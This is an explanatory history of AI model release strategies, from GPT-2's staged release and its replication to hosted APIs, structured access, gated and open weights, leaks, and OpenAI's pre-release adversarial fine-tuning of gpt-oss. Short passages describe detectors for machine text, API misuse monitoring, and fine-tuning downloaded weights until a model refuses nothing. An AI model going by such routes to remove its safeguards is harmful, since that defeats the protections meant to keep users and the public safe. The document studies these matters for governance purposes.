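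Three of the researchers, Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2019), defended the decision at more length in *Pretrained AI Models*. They argue that scientists are bad at restraining themselves and that AI researchers are likely to be worse than most. AI teams compete on shared tests with public rankings, and psychologists have found that people work hardest towards specific, difficult goals. When a model reaches the top of a ranking, someone designs a harder test and the competition continues. It is unrealistic to expect people in this position to judge their own work coolly. The three also thought OpenAI had restrained itself very little, since it withheld a file but continued the research and told everyone about the result. They point out that knowing something is possible often spurs others on more than a description of how to do it. The mystery around GPT-2 attracted Leahy, for example.

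This diagnosis is convincing, but it does not justify releasing CTRL. If researchers cannot judge their own work objectively, neither can Salesforce's researchers, and they still made the decision. The argument supports giving somebody else the power to decide, which nobody else had in 2019.

### What a copy cost

How many groups had to wait for OpenAI's release depended largely on the price of training a comparable model. GPT-2's code was partly public and its training text came from the open web, so the main obstacle was computing. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has since estimated that OpenAI's own training run cost $43,008, based on 32 Google processors running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each.

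| Training run | Cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 | about $43,000 | One run, at 2019 prices |
| Leahy's attempt | about $43,000 | Donated computing, by Leahy's own estimate |
| Largest Grover | $35,000 | $25,000 of computing, $10,000 to collect articles |
| Brown, whole project | $500,000 | Donated computing for ten models |
| Brown, one model | about $50,000 | Renting the same computing from a cloud company |
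| A patient imitator | under $10,000 | Gokaslan's estimate for one slow run |

The two Brown figures are consistent, because the $500,000 covered ten models at $50,000 each. The students changed the dataset or another detail each time. The first model turned out to be the best, so Gokaslan told Shevlane that most of the computing had been wasted. The students' post originally gave the $500,000 figure. A reader asked whether "you can too" meant anyone with a spare $500,000, and the students soon removed the figure. Gokaslan thought someone who did no experiments and could wait more than a month for slower machines would need less than $10,000.

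Still, the students could not have known that their first attempt would be the best. People who copy a model without a complete recipe also pay for their mistakes, and Leahy's $43,000 went toward a model that was probably less capable than the smallest GPT-2. The lower prices apply to later developers who can use working code. Each published replication therefore made the next one cheaper, so a delay that relied on cost would have become less effective every month.

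These sums would have stopped most individuals unless somebody else was paying, but not a government or a large criminal group. (Leahy spent only €600 to €800 of his own money.) The price has since fallen sharply. Karpathy reported in January 2026 that he could beat GPT-2's average on a set of 22 tests for about $73 of computing, roughly a six-hundredth of the original cost.

### Why Google gave the computing away

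Leahy, the Brown students, the Grover team and Salesforce all trained their models on Google's cloud service. The two student projects got their computing free from the TensorFlow Research Cloud, a programme that lends Google's AI processors, called TPUs, to researchers and start-ups.

In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), the technical companion to his announcement, Leahy recalls that he never formally applied for the larger machines. He just mentioned that he was short of computing power, and the Google team usually gave him what he needed. At one point he had practically given up because his processors had too little memory. When the team then wrote to ask for feedback on its hardware, he explained the problem, and they offered him a far bigger system. He trained his model for about a week on a machine he believed was more powerful than OpenAI's.

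Leahy thought somebody at Google found the whole thing funny. Gokaslan gave Shevlane a better explanation. Engineers have to write the code for a very large model to suit a particular kind of processor. If the first public copies of GPT-2 ran on TPUs, researchers who built on them would probably stay with TPUs, and companies that did the same would have to pay to use them. For some months in 2019, training a model of this size was much easier on Google's hardware than on NVIDIA's, and Google had an interest in papers that demonstrated this. The advantage shrank when NVIDIA published its Megatron code in August.

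This account of the donor's motives comes from a recipient, but it fits how the team treated the Brown students. The students had applied through the website without success, then found somebody at their university who knew the head of the programme. The team was happy to help but asked them to release the model quietly. Leahy had attracted a lot of attention, and according to Gokaslan, the head of the programme did not want a news story about Google handing out "lots of dangerous compute". Gokaslan and colleagues thanked Google in their post and added that its help did not mean it endorsed their views.

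OpenAI therefore had to persuade other researchers to wait, and it also needed the cooperation of a hardware supplier that benefited when people copied GPT-2. But this was only one team at one company, and a refusal might have delayed the students by months. It probably would not have stopped them for good, since a friend of theirs worked at a start-up with unused Google credits.

### Did easy replication make the delay pointless?

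Many researchers thought that others could soon reproduce GPT-2. An assistant professor at New York University told reporters that one person with enough computing power could do it in a month or two. In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), Hugh Zhang argued that other people rediscover any published advance within years, if not months, unless an outside force stops the research. He thought governments have to do this for weapons such as nuclear bombs, but that technologies that deceive people lose most of their power once everyone knows about them. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs, he argued, because few people knew that photographs could be altered, whereas Photoshop has done limited damage because everybody has heard of it.

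This argument is weak because being able to copy a model doesn't mean publishing a copy at once. OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but the first good public copy took more than six months to appear. Some groups with the necessary skill chose to wait, and Leahy found that copying was harder than it looked from outside. Zhang's "months" were also the delay OpenAI wanted. Near the end of his essay, he accepts that a short delay can be sensible for an especially dangerous deceptive technology if the developer commits to a release date, which OpenAI never did.

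Shevlane calls the staged release "a partial success" and estimates that it took about four to seven months before a malicious person could download a model similar to the full GPT-2. The lower figure roughly fits Grover-Mega, which researchers could get from late May after a light check that an impostor might have passed. The Brown copy appeared after six months. Its student creators needed a sponsor to copy a model of GPT-2's size, but the model was small enough that they found one. CTRL appeared after about seven months.

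The estimate measures how long the model stayed out of reach, not how much harm the delay prevented. Solaiman and colleagues sorted possible abusers into people with few skills, people who can program moderately well, and well-funded professionals such as state agencies. They concluded that staged release mainly affects the first two groups. In the online forums OpenAI watched, people who discussed misusing GPT-2 seemed to know little about the technology, and their interest had faded by mid-May. OpenAI thought news coverage had attracted them. So the delay did little against those most able to do damage, and many of the people it kept out could not have done much with the weights. It probably mattered most for people in between, who could build a spam tool around a finished model but could not train one.

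OpenAI also saw no significant misuse in the weeks after the Brown and Salesforce releases. This suggests an earlier release of GPT-2 would not have been a disaster, although misuse by state agencies is hard to observe and a few weeks is a short time. Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, told MIT Technology Review that the delay was not particularly useful for a model so easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent for later models.

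### Did withholding hurt the defenders?

Cohen's more serious charge in the same article was that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for recognising their own output. Zellers had said much the same about Grover. If they were right, the delay did more harm than good.

OpenAI's own results support part of this. Until May, the smallest GPT-2 was the only version most outsiders could use to generate text, and it was a poor substitute for the full model. A detector that OpenAI trained on the small model's text classified about 79% of passages correctly when tested on the full model's text, compared with 96% for one trained on the full model's text. The method for choosing words mattered even more. A detector trained only on text in which GPT-2 chose among its 40 most likely next words was about 99%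 accurate on more text of that kind, but no better than chance when GPT-2 chose without that limit. Defenders also need the weights to find out what happens when attackers train a model further. After OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one simple detector fell to 76%.

But Cohen was probably wrong that the generator makes the best detector. OpenAI got its strongest results from RoBERTa, a model designed to fill in missing words, not to write text. It did better than a GPT-2 of similar size. RoBERTa was already public, so outsiders lacked only a wide enough range of GPT-2 output to train it on. OpenAI could have published that output without the weights, and it began publishing some of it in May.

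A deeper objection is that detectors may not keep up, however many people work on them. OpenAI's simplest detector was right 88% of the time on text from the smallest GPT-2 and 74% on text from the largest. If a model's text had exactly the same statistical pattern as human writing, no program that looked only at the words could tell them apart. Solaiman and colleagues expected "a cat and mouse game", and thought websites would have to rely more on other clues, such as how quickly an account posts. Even a good detector protects nobody until websites pay to run it and readers care about the result, as Zellers conceded to Shevlane. Publishing a model's weights to help defenders also helps attackers, who can use them without waiting for websites to install anything.

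Shevlane asked Zellers whether giving the public 1,000 machine guns and 1,000 bulletproof vests would make the world safer. Zellers said it would not, but that he would give the guns to researchers so that they could design better vests. His answer supports sharing weights with people who work on defences, but not releasing them to everyone, as Brown and Salesforce did.

It also counts against OpenAI, which had only four research partners by August. If it had let the Grover team and the Brown students study the full GPT-2 under an agreement, they might never have trained their own models, and the Brown students would have had less reason to publish one. Solaiman and colleagues point out that more partners would have meant more chances of a leak, and each agreement was already taking OpenAI a long time to negotiate. But a leak was only a possibility, while the students did put their copy online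 in August.

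## Why did larger companies keep models on their own servers?

Google, Microsoft and Facebook all withheld models, or parts of them, between 2019 and 2022, and none committed to releasing them later. The reasons they gave ranged from cheating at online poker to offensive chatbots. In June 2020 OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers and let approved customers send text to it. This suited a company better than either withholding a model or publishing it, because OpenAI could earn money, cut off people who abused the model, and never have to decide when to publish the weights.

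### What the companies withheld

In July 2019, while OpenAI was still holding back the two largest versions of GPT-2, Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University announced Pluribus, a program that beat leading professionals at six-player poker. Facebook described Pluribus in a blog post and a paper in Science but did not publish the code. Business Insider reported that Facebook feared people would lose trust in online poker if any opponent might be a superhuman program.

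The case for withholding Pluribus was stronger than the case for withholding GPT-2. Poker cheats have an obvious motive to use such a program, and few people need one for anything else. Training Pluribus also took only about $150 worth of cloud computing, according to Fortune (2019), so the real obstacle to copying it was the lack of code rather than the computing, as it was with GPT-2.

Facebook may also not have been free to publish all of the code, for commercial reasons. Noam Brown, one of the two designers, told Fortune that neither he nor Facebook had any immediate plans to sell the technology. But Pluribus included large parts of the technology and code that the other designer, Tuomas Sandholm, had developed in his university laboratory. Two companies he had founded held exclusive licences to that work, according to Carnegie Mellon University, and one of them applied it to poker.

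In late 2019, Microsoft released only part of DialoGPT, a chatbot that its researchers had trained on Reddit conversations. They published the weights but left out the decoder, the short piece of code that turns the model's probabilities into words, and the chatbot was unusable without one. They warned that its replies could be offensive or biased, and that it tended to agree with unethical statements. But replacement decoders were easy to find, and one of the researchers linked to some on the project's own page.

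In February 2020 Microsoft announced Turing-NLG, a language model with 17 billion parameters, but did not release its weights. CAMERON, the senior member of OpenAI who also explained NVIDIA's decision on Megatron, told Shevlane that Microsoft was worried about the risks of text generation. This is somewhat better than a guess, because CAMERON was in contact with Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, but it is still an outsider's account.

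Google announced Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, in January 2020 but withheld it. Its researchers wrote that they were not yet releasing a demonstration because safety and bias were difficult problems. They said they were weighing the risks and benefits of publishing the weights and might do so "in the coming months". This is the closest that any of these companies came to announcing a second stage, though Google did not commit to one. Google also withheld the weights of two later language models, LaMDA and PaLM, which it presented in January and April 2022.

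Iulia Turc, a former software engineer at Google Research, has called ethical concerns "the single most important reason" for withholding the language models Turc knew about, including LaMDA. Turc admitted that this can sound like public relations, but thought managers further up were genuinely worried about such models falling into the wrong hands. Google was also very sceptical of using generative models even in its own internal products, according to Turc. If Google had only wanted to keep its models from competitors, it would have had no reason to avoid using them itself. Still, Turc could speak only for one part of the company.

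Other parts of Google published freely. In October 2019, weeks before OpenAI released the full GPT-2, Google released T5 with its weights, code and training data. The largest version had 11 billion parameters, about seven times as many as the full GPT-2. Google's researchers said they wanted to help others adapt trained models to new tasks. Google also published the weights of another large model, Switch Transformer, in January 2021, although it had withheld a similar model, G-Shard, a few months earlier.

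Size therefore cannot explain what Google withheld. Intended use may be a better explanation. Researchers mostly used T5 for tasks with a definite answer, such as translation, whereas Meena and LaMDA were built for open-ended conversation. OpenAI had worried about deliberate misuse of GPT-2, but Google and Microsoft wrote more about what a chatbot might say to ordinary users, which could harm those users and embarrass the company. Both concerns are reasons to withhold a chatbot, so we cannot tell from the decision alone which mattered more.

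### Who can stop a release

Companies, unlike universities, can enforce a decision to keep a model on their own servers through internal reviews, though they rarely block a paper. CAMPBELL, a doctoral student at a European university, told Shevlane that a lab paying someone $200,000 a year can tell them to follow its norms. Companies also employ lawyers, press officers and policy staff, who are more likely than researchers to worry about a release.

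GPT-2 may have influenced these reviews directly. In March 2019, staff at OpenAI and the Partnership on AI organised a dinner where researchers and corporate managers discussed whether companies should check papers for malicious uses before publication. They did not agree, but according to someone at the Partnership, one guest who had recently designed a major lab's review process left keen to look into adding such a check.

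Shevlane thinks internal review probably explains why companies withheld some models. That is plausible, but he could not get interviews with the researchers behind Pluribus, DialoGPT, Turing-NLG or Meena, so nobody has confirmed that a reviewer stopped any of them. Internal review can also suppress criticism. In 2020, Google's reviewers asked Timnit Gebru, one of its researchers, to hold off publishing a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said the paper did not yet meet its academic standards, but many outsiders suspected that the company wanted to avoid discussion of those risks. Gebru left over the dispute.

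### How GPT-3 became a service

OpenAI finished GPT-3 months before saying anything about it publicly. The largest version had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as the full GPT-2, and needed more than 100 times as much computing to train. Some of OpenAI's staff worried that the results would encourage others to race towards more powerful AI. They delayed the paper and then, according to CAMERON, deliberately made it big and dull, with many graphs and few examples of what the model could write. OpenAI published it in May 2020 without a blog post.

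The hosted service began around January 2020, when some of OpenAI's researchers wanted an easy way for colleagues to try the model, because they learned more about it when more people used it. They soon realized that it might be good enough to sell. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before, and CAMERON said that showing the company could make money was good for that relationship. ROBIN, another member of OpenAI, saw the service as "unfinished business from GPT-2".

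When OpenAI (2020) opened the service in June, it explained why it had not published the weights:

- Selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work.
- The models were so large that only bigger companies could run them, so a hosted version would reach more people.
- OpenAI could respond to misuse more easily, and it felt "inherently safer" to widen access over time than to publish something it could not take back.

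The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) opened by noting that OpenAI, which had withheld its text generator the year before for fear of misuse, now wanted to sell the technology. The two positions are easier to reconcile than they sound, because OpenAI was selling the use of a model, not the model itself. But OpenAI gave money as its first reason for this approach and misuse as its last.

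The second reason was also sound. Connor Leahy, who had copied GPT-2 as a student, later worked on an open version of GPT-3. He told Shevlane that just running a model of that size required hundreds of thousands of dollars of hardware, and he agreed that a hosted model is in some ways more open than a file almost nobody can use.

Larger models also took longer for others to reproduce, which helped companies keep control of them. Someone had published a model comparable to GPT-2 within four to seven months, but in February 2022, about two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3, there was still no public model of equal size. OPT-175B, from Facebook's parent company Meta, arrived that May. OpenAI had not expected such a long lead, and CAMERON had put it at "a year, at best". Without that lead, people who disliked OpenAI's rules could have used a comparable model from another source.

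### What OpenAI could see and stop

A customer's program sends text to OpenAI's servers, along with settings such as how long the answer should be and how readily the model should pick unlikely words. The model runs on those servers, which send back its continuation. By default, the customer can also see the five most likely candidates for each token, with their probabilities. OpenAI probably limits the number because full probabilities would help someone train an imitation of the model. From December 2021, customers could also fine-tune GPT-3. They uploaded examples, and OpenAI trained the new version and kept it on its own servers.

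Because GPT-3 ran on OpenAI's servers, OpenAI saw every request. By March 2021 the model was producing an average of 4.5 billion words a day, far too many for people to read, so OpenAI built programs to look for particular kinds of misuse, such as political propaganda. OpenAI also had to approve applications built on GPT-3 before developers could launch them. It asked who would use the application, how open-ended it was and how the developer would deal with misuse. Staff sometimes logged in and tried to abuse the application themselves.

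In April 2021 it emerged that players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on GPT-3, were generating sexual stories about children. OpenAI detected this through its monitoring and asked the game's makers to add a filter. Players then complained that the filter also caught harmless phrases such as "8-year-old laptop". With GPT-2, OpenAI would probably not have known about the stories and could not have done anything about them.

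Liam Porr, an undergraduate at Berkeley, showed a limit of this control in the summer of 2020. He had no access to GPT-3, but he found a doctoral student who was willing to run his prompts. He posted the results as self-help articles, about one a day for two weeks, without saying that a model had written them. One reached the top of Hacker News, a popular technology forum. OpenAI did not intervene, and Porr stopped by choice. The text was harmless and became deceptive only when he posted it as human writing. OpenAI could not see that step from its servers, so a careful propagandist could deceive readers in the same way.

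Later evidence is more favourable to hosting. In a comment to a US government agency on open weights, OpenAI (2024) reported that it had worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It argued that this would have been impossible if the hackers had run the models on their own machines. This is true of detection, but it is less clear how much harm OpenAI prevented, since people who lose access to one model can try another.

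### From a waiting list to general use

OpenAI started with a private beta, a trial for selected customers. The first users included companies such as Reddit and researchers at the Middlebury Institute, which had already studied GPT-2. OpenAI's academic partners also included the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, the two institutions behind Grover. Hosting the model let OpenAI give researchers more than the demonstration it had offered the Washington team in 2019, without giving them the model file.

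Demand far exceeded the number of places. Tens of thousands of people applied to the academic programme alone, and OpenAI gave priority to work on fairness and representation. In September 2020 OpenAI also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's products (OpenAI, 2020). By March 2021, tens of thousands of developers were using the model in more than 300 applications, according to VentureBeat.

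On 18 November 2021, 17 months after the launch, OpenAI (2021) removed the waiting list for developers in the countries it served. It credited better safeguards, including a free content filter and models that followed instructions more reliably. In the same post it tightened some of its rules, prohibiting adult content, for example, because its systems could not reliably distinguish harmful cases from acceptable ones. With GPT-2, OpenAI could never have admitted more people and narrowed what they could do at the same time.

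The rules also covered far more than fake text, OpenAI's main worry in 2019. For instance, OpenAI treated medical diagnosis and sorting tweets by political sentiment as risky uses. Shevlane argues that developers pay attention to the risks they can do something about. When OpenAI could only publish or withhold a whole model, it had little reason to draw up a detailed list of risky uses. GPT-3 was also more capable, and OpenAI had had another year to think, so better control is probably only part of the explanation.

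### Structured access

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) named the general idea "structured access", in which a developer lets people use an AI system at arm's length and controls the interaction in two ways. Use controls determine who may use the system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the system or building their own version to get around the use controls. A developer needs both, because a ban on spam does little if a spammer can download the model and remove the safeguards.

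The argument is based on a model being both information and a tool. Its weights are a file that people can copy, and also run on a suitable computer to do useful work. A developer who shares the file has to decide how much of it to share, and no portion allows only the good uses. DialoGPT without its decoder is the clearest example. GPT-2's smaller versions had a similar problem, because they were worse at nearly everything, including legitimate tasks. Shevlane therefore classes GPT-2 as selective disclosure rather than structured access. A developer who hosts a model can give certain people access to certain uses and withdraw that access later.

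One objection is that selling access makes the developer very powerful, because it decides which uses are legitimate and customers have little say. Shevlane replies that publishing the weights would not give the public that power either, since each person could use the model as they liked but could not control how others used it. Governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access instead, and a shared hosting organisation could apply them for developers who cannot afford their own service.

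This reply works better as a proposal than as a defence of what OpenAI did in 2020. OpenAI wrote the rules and judged its customers itself, much as the Grover team had done with its application form, but OpenAI also charged money. Freedom to use the model is also still useful to a researcher who wants to examine its weights, which the hosted service did not allow.

### Who copied the hosted model

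AI21 Labs, which had deferred to OpenAI in 2019 out of respect for colleagues, followed its example again in 2021 with Jurassic-1, a family of models similar to GPT-3. It did not release the weights of the largest, Jurassic-1-Jumbo, but offered access through its own service, with a free tier open to anyone who signed up. This time its stated aim was to speed up AI development and make the technology widely available. Its usage rules closely resembled OpenAI's, and Shevlane found that AI21's name in its terms of use often linked to OpenAI's charter, presumably by mistake.

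The Canadian company Cohere also sold hosted access under similar rules, and in China, Inspur did much the same with its model Yuan 1.0. OpenAI had hoped for some of this. ROBIN said it had published its documentation partly to shape how others governed language models. But these companies also had a simpler reason to copy OpenAI, which had shown that people would pay. That reason was likely to last longer than AI21's deference in 2019.

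It was harder for other companies to copy OpenAI's rules than to host models on their own servers. ROBIN suggests that few companies offering models through an API checked their customers' applications as closely as OpenAI did. A developer that hosts a model only to make money can control how it is used, but may not do so.

### DALL-E 2 and Imagen

OpenAI opened DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, more quickly and in clearer steps than GPT-3.

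| Date in 2022 | Who could use DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|
| April | 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users |
| 18 May | Up to 1,000 more people a week from the waiting list |
| 20 July | A million people from the waiting list, invited over several weeks |
| September | Anyone who signed up |
| 3 November | Developers, through an API |

OpenAI studied each group before admitting the next. In May, *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reported that users had made more than 3 million images. The company's systems or users had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that people downloaded or shared publicly, and reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flagged images as violations. Even if people had shared all 3 million, that would be at most about 450 confirmed cases. The figure is reassuring about those users, but it is weaker evidence of how a million strangers would behave, because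 OpenAI had chosen many of the users because it trusted them and had asked them not to share realistic faces.

By July OpenAI had added technical limits. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) says the service rejected uploaded pictures with realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures. The same announcement introduced paid credits, so OpenAI again widened access and began charging at the same time. When OpenAI dropped the waiting list, its announcement, *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), described the whole process as "iterative deployment", a phrase OpenAI kept using for later products.

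Google was much slower to give outsiders access to its own image generator, Imagen. On the 2022 web page presenting the model, Google's researchers explained that they would not release the code or a public demonstration. They were concerned about misuse but wrote more about the training data, which included pornography and racist slurs. In early tests, Imagen tended to generate people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes. The researchers planned to look for a responsible way to give outsiders access but set no date.

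That November Google announced two small demonstrations in AI Test Kitchen, an app that already offered three narrow ones based on LaMDA, according to 9to5Google's *AI Test Kitchen adding text-to-image demos as Google releases short stories* (2022). Users had to join a waiting list. They could design a city in one demonstration and a monster in the other, but could not request pictures of anything else, such as a politician. Google later sold developers access to Imagen through its cloud service, with safety filters. In hindsight this looks like a staged release, but Google had not announced these steps when it first withheld the model.

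### What companies still published

Developers that kept their models often still published how they had built them. The developers of nine language models patterned on GPT-3 between 2020 and 2022 almost always described the design and training settings, such as how strongly each example adjusts the weights. They were much less willing to share anything that others could use directly. They released no training code for five of the nine models, and complete training data for only one, GPT-NeoX-20B. Before May 2022, no developer had given outsiders the weights of a model as large as GPT-3.

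Good training settings are worth money because finding them takes a lot of computing. One researcher who has trained large models at a company estimated that the search takes about 10% of the total computing, and certainly between 1% and 30%. The volunteers who trained GPT-NeoX-20B based their settings on GPT-3's because they could not afford to search for their own. Companies probably publish such details so that other researchers can judge the work, since a lab that impresses researchers can hire them more easily.

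A company may publish its work for several reasons, including prestige, attracting investors and the field's habit of openness. It has to weigh these against the help it gives competitors, the attention it may attract from regulators and the harm people might do with the work. The balance depends on what the company sells. NVIDIA published Megatron's code because it sells processors, while AI21 sold access to its models and so had good reason to keep them on its own servers. Google, DeepMind and OpenAI all gave misuse as one reason for some of their release decisions, but each also had valuable technology to protect.

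Publishing the method but not the model makes much more sense if the main danger is misuse of that model than if it is a race to build stronger ones. Leahy told Shevlane that "99.9% of the damage of GPT-3" was done when the paper appeared, because it showed everyone that making models bigger worked. The number is rhetorical, but several groups in China and elsewhere did go on to build similar models, and OpenAI's control over its customers did nothing to slow them down.

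### Is hosted access still staged release?

Shevlane calls the API "a natural progression" from the staged release of GPT-2. In both cases OpenAI used a temporary lead to learn how people behaved before it gave more of them access. OpenAI said at the start that it meant to broaden access to GPT-3 over time, and it kept studying misuse as it did so. GPT-3's release from June 2020 to November 2021 was therefore staged by the strict definition, and so was DALL-E 2's.

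The pauses mattered less than they had with GPT-2, however, because OpenAI could now undo a step. It could offer the largest version immediately and change the rules when something went wrong. (Taking a use away still had a price, because a customer might have built a business on it.)

With GPT-3, OpenAI no longer treated publishing the weights as the final stage of a release. Customers were waiting for accounts, and once they had them, OpenAI had met its promise and had no further stage to justify or delay. If it had published the weights, it would have lost both its income and its ability to stop abuse.

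Pluribus, Turing-NLG and PaLM belong in a different category because their makers announced them without a plan for later access. Solaiman found that, among prominent AI systems released from 2018 to 2022, developers more often closed or limited their language models after GPT-2, especially the larger ones. Companies of this kind account for much of that shift. OpenAI was the company that most often restricted access without closing it completely, while Google and DeepMind most often gave outsiders no access.

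## Why did other groups publish weights again, and did they do it in stages?

In 2022 EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience each gave outsiders the weights of a large language model, arguing that researchers cannot properly study a model they cannot run. Some of these releases and several later ones came in stages, but the stages were short and often had little to do with safety. Leaks ended two of the stages early. More recently, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai have delayed publishing weights to test for dangerous abilities first. Moonshot, another Chinese company, waited 12 days in 2026 before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro and gave no reason in its announcement.

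### The complaint about closed models

EleutherAI, a volunteer group formed online to build an open counterpart to GPT-3, published GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022. The model has 20 billion parameters. In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) complained that large language models had become things people "train and publish about, but do not actually release". They knew of only five freely available models or families of this type larger than GPT-2. The largest had 13 billion parameters, and one of the others did not run with its published code.

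EleutherAI cared about size because some abilities appear only in larger models, so researchers cannot study them in small ones. It also wanted to help people who examine a network's internals to find out how it produces its answers, which they cannot do through a hosted service. It therefore published copies of the model saved after every 1,000 of its 150,000 training steps, so that others could see how the model changed as it learned.

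Black and colleagues also disputed the safety case for withholding weights. They argued that developers who call a model too dangerous to release still use it themselves, so their actual claim is that other people should not have it. They added that the companies and governments that can afford to train such models are far more likely than a random individual to do large-scale harm with them.

The first point is a fair reason to distrust a developer's motives, but it does not show that publishing is safe, because the developer cannot monitor downloaded copies. The second compares one company with one individual, but publishing gives the model to every individual at once. EleutherAI gave better evidence for the benefits by listing papers that earlier open models had made possible, including one on how much training text models memorise. It accepted that the release might speed up work on more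 capable models, but judged the benefits to be larger.

Connor Leahy, who had withheld his copy of GPT-2 in 2019, co-wrote the paper. Publishing GPT-NeoX-20B was less of a reversal than it seems, because he had withheld GPT-2 to give OpenAI more time. By February 2022, OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3, a model nearly nine times the size of GPT-NeoX-20B, for 20 months.

EleutherAI (2022) announced GPT-NeoX-20B a week before anyone could download it. During that week, people could try the model on GooseAI, a paid hosting service, as The Decoder reported. EleutherAI explained that the delay was a thank-you to the donors of its computing power, one of which, CoreWeave, helped to run GooseAI. Access came in two steps, but this was not a staged release by the strict definition, because nobody used the week to study risks.

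### OPT-175B and BLOOM

Meta published its OPT models in May 2022. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) complained, much as EleutherAI did, that customers of a paid API could send text to a model but not examine its weights, and that this held back work on bias and toxic language. They thought the whole research community should define what counts as harm, and that it could do so only if it had models to study.

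OPT-175B's developers also had an environmental reason for releasing its weights. They estimated that developing the model had caused 75 tons of carbon emissions, or roughly twice that with trial runs and downtime, and cited an estimate of 500 tons for GPT-3. If every lab that wanted to study a model of this size had to train its own, total emissions would grow quickly.

Meta released eight models with between 125 million and 66 billion parameters, but researchers had to apply for access to the largest model, which had 175 billion. Meta accepted people from universities, government, civil society and industrial research laboratories, and its licence ruled out commercial use. It also published its training code and a logbook of what had gone wrong, including hardware failures that led to at least 35 manual restarts.

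Meta had reason to be careful with its largest model, OPT-175B. In Meta's own tests, the model produced toxic text more often than GPT-3 or Google's PaLM. Meta wanted a close copy of GPT-3, so it deliberately left out known methods for reducing toxicity, and it called the technology "premature for commercial deployment". It gave researchers the model hoping they would measure its known faults before anyone built products on it.

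The Grover team had made a similar arrangement in 2019, but it opened its largest model to everyone within four months. Meta wrote that it wanted research to come before "broader commercial deployment", which hints at a later step. But it did not plan one, so OPT-175B was a case of gated weights.

BigScience, a project of more than 1,000 researchers, released BLOOM in July 2022. The model has 176 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3 (*BLOOM*, 2022). In its announcement, the project said that universities, nonprofits and smaller companies found it hard to create, study or even use such models because only a few industrial laboratories had full access to them. The model's documentation, reprinted in *Stronger Together* (2023), lists 46 human languages and 13 programming languages.

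BigScience built BLOOM in the open, with over 30 working groups, and relied on a "responsible AI licence" to limit misuse. Users agree not to use the model for a list of harmful purposes. The licence is firmer than the code of conduct Salesforce attached to CTRL in 2019, which had no legal force. But BigScience was no better able than Salesforce to see what people did with a downloaded model, and a licence is hard to enforce when misuse goes unnoticed.

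The BLOOM paper lists contributors from both sides of the argument over GPT-2, including Aaron Gokaslan, who had published a copy of GPT-2 to show that withholding it was pointless, and Irene Solaiman, who had led OpenAI's report on why it released the model in stages.

### Two leaks

In August 2022, the London company Stability AI tried to release its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in stages. It first let people use the model on its servers and planned to publish the weights afterwards. According to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. Stability AI published them itself that same month, so the leak probably shortened the hosted-only stage by days rather than months. But after the leak, the company could no longer use that stage to learn about the model before its weights were in circulation.

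The leak of Meta's LLaMA was more serious, because Meta had not planned to release the weights publicly at all. Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023, in four sizes of up to 65 billion parameters. It sent the weights for non-commercial use only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Within another two weeks, hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops.

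Solaiman had pointed out this weakness of gated weights. If a developer approves 1,000 applicants and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of passing the weights on, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Letting more researchers examine a model before publication therefore makes it more likely that the weights will become public early.

Solaiman still considers gating a useful barrier, and some gates have held. A Nordic team first sent the weights of its GPT-SW3 models to applicants from the region who wanted them for research, and checked each application by hand. Later it released them to everyone, as *GPT-SW3* (2023) describes. This followed the order of a staged release more closely than OPT did. However, the team justified the open release with transparency, reproducibility and similar general benefits, which it could have cited just as well on the first day.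 (A model for Swedish and its neighbours also attracts fewer people who are eager to leak it.)

In July 2023 Meta published Llama 2 for anyone who accepted its licence, including most businesses, rather than going back to application forms of this kind. The leak may have made this decision easier, since many people already had a model of similar size, but it cannot have been the whole reason, because Meta could have kept the new model on its servers.

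Meta delayed one version of Llama 2 for safety. It released versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters but held back one with 34 billion, because it had not had time to finish red-teaming it (having people attack the model to find its faults). OpenAI had used size as a rough measure of danger in 2019, but Meta released a model twice as large as the one it held back, because it had tested the larger one. Meta released later models in order of size, though not for safety. The Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters came out in April 2024, and the version with 405 billion followed in July because Meta was still training it in April.

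### What a developer can learn before publishing

Nobody can recall published weights, so a developer has to do all its staging beforehand. The obvious way is to host the model first, which shows what ordinary users ask for and how they get around the rules, but only under conditions that end when the weights are published. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the developer's filters and fine-tune the model until it no longer refuses anything. If a hosted stage draws few complaints, that is weak evidence about what people will do with the weights.

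OpenAI dealt with this problem in 2025, when it twice postponed the release of its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. In June its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the researchers had come up with something unexpected and needed more time. On 11 July he announced a second delay, for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, and gave no new date. He pointed out that OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were out.

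The company then fine-tuned the larger model on biology and hacking tasks to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. It concluded that even the altered version stayed below the level at which its own rules require stronger protection. On 5 August it published both models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, without staging the release, although it had invented staged release for language models. However, its tests were better suited to open weights than watching for misuse between stages had been in 2019.

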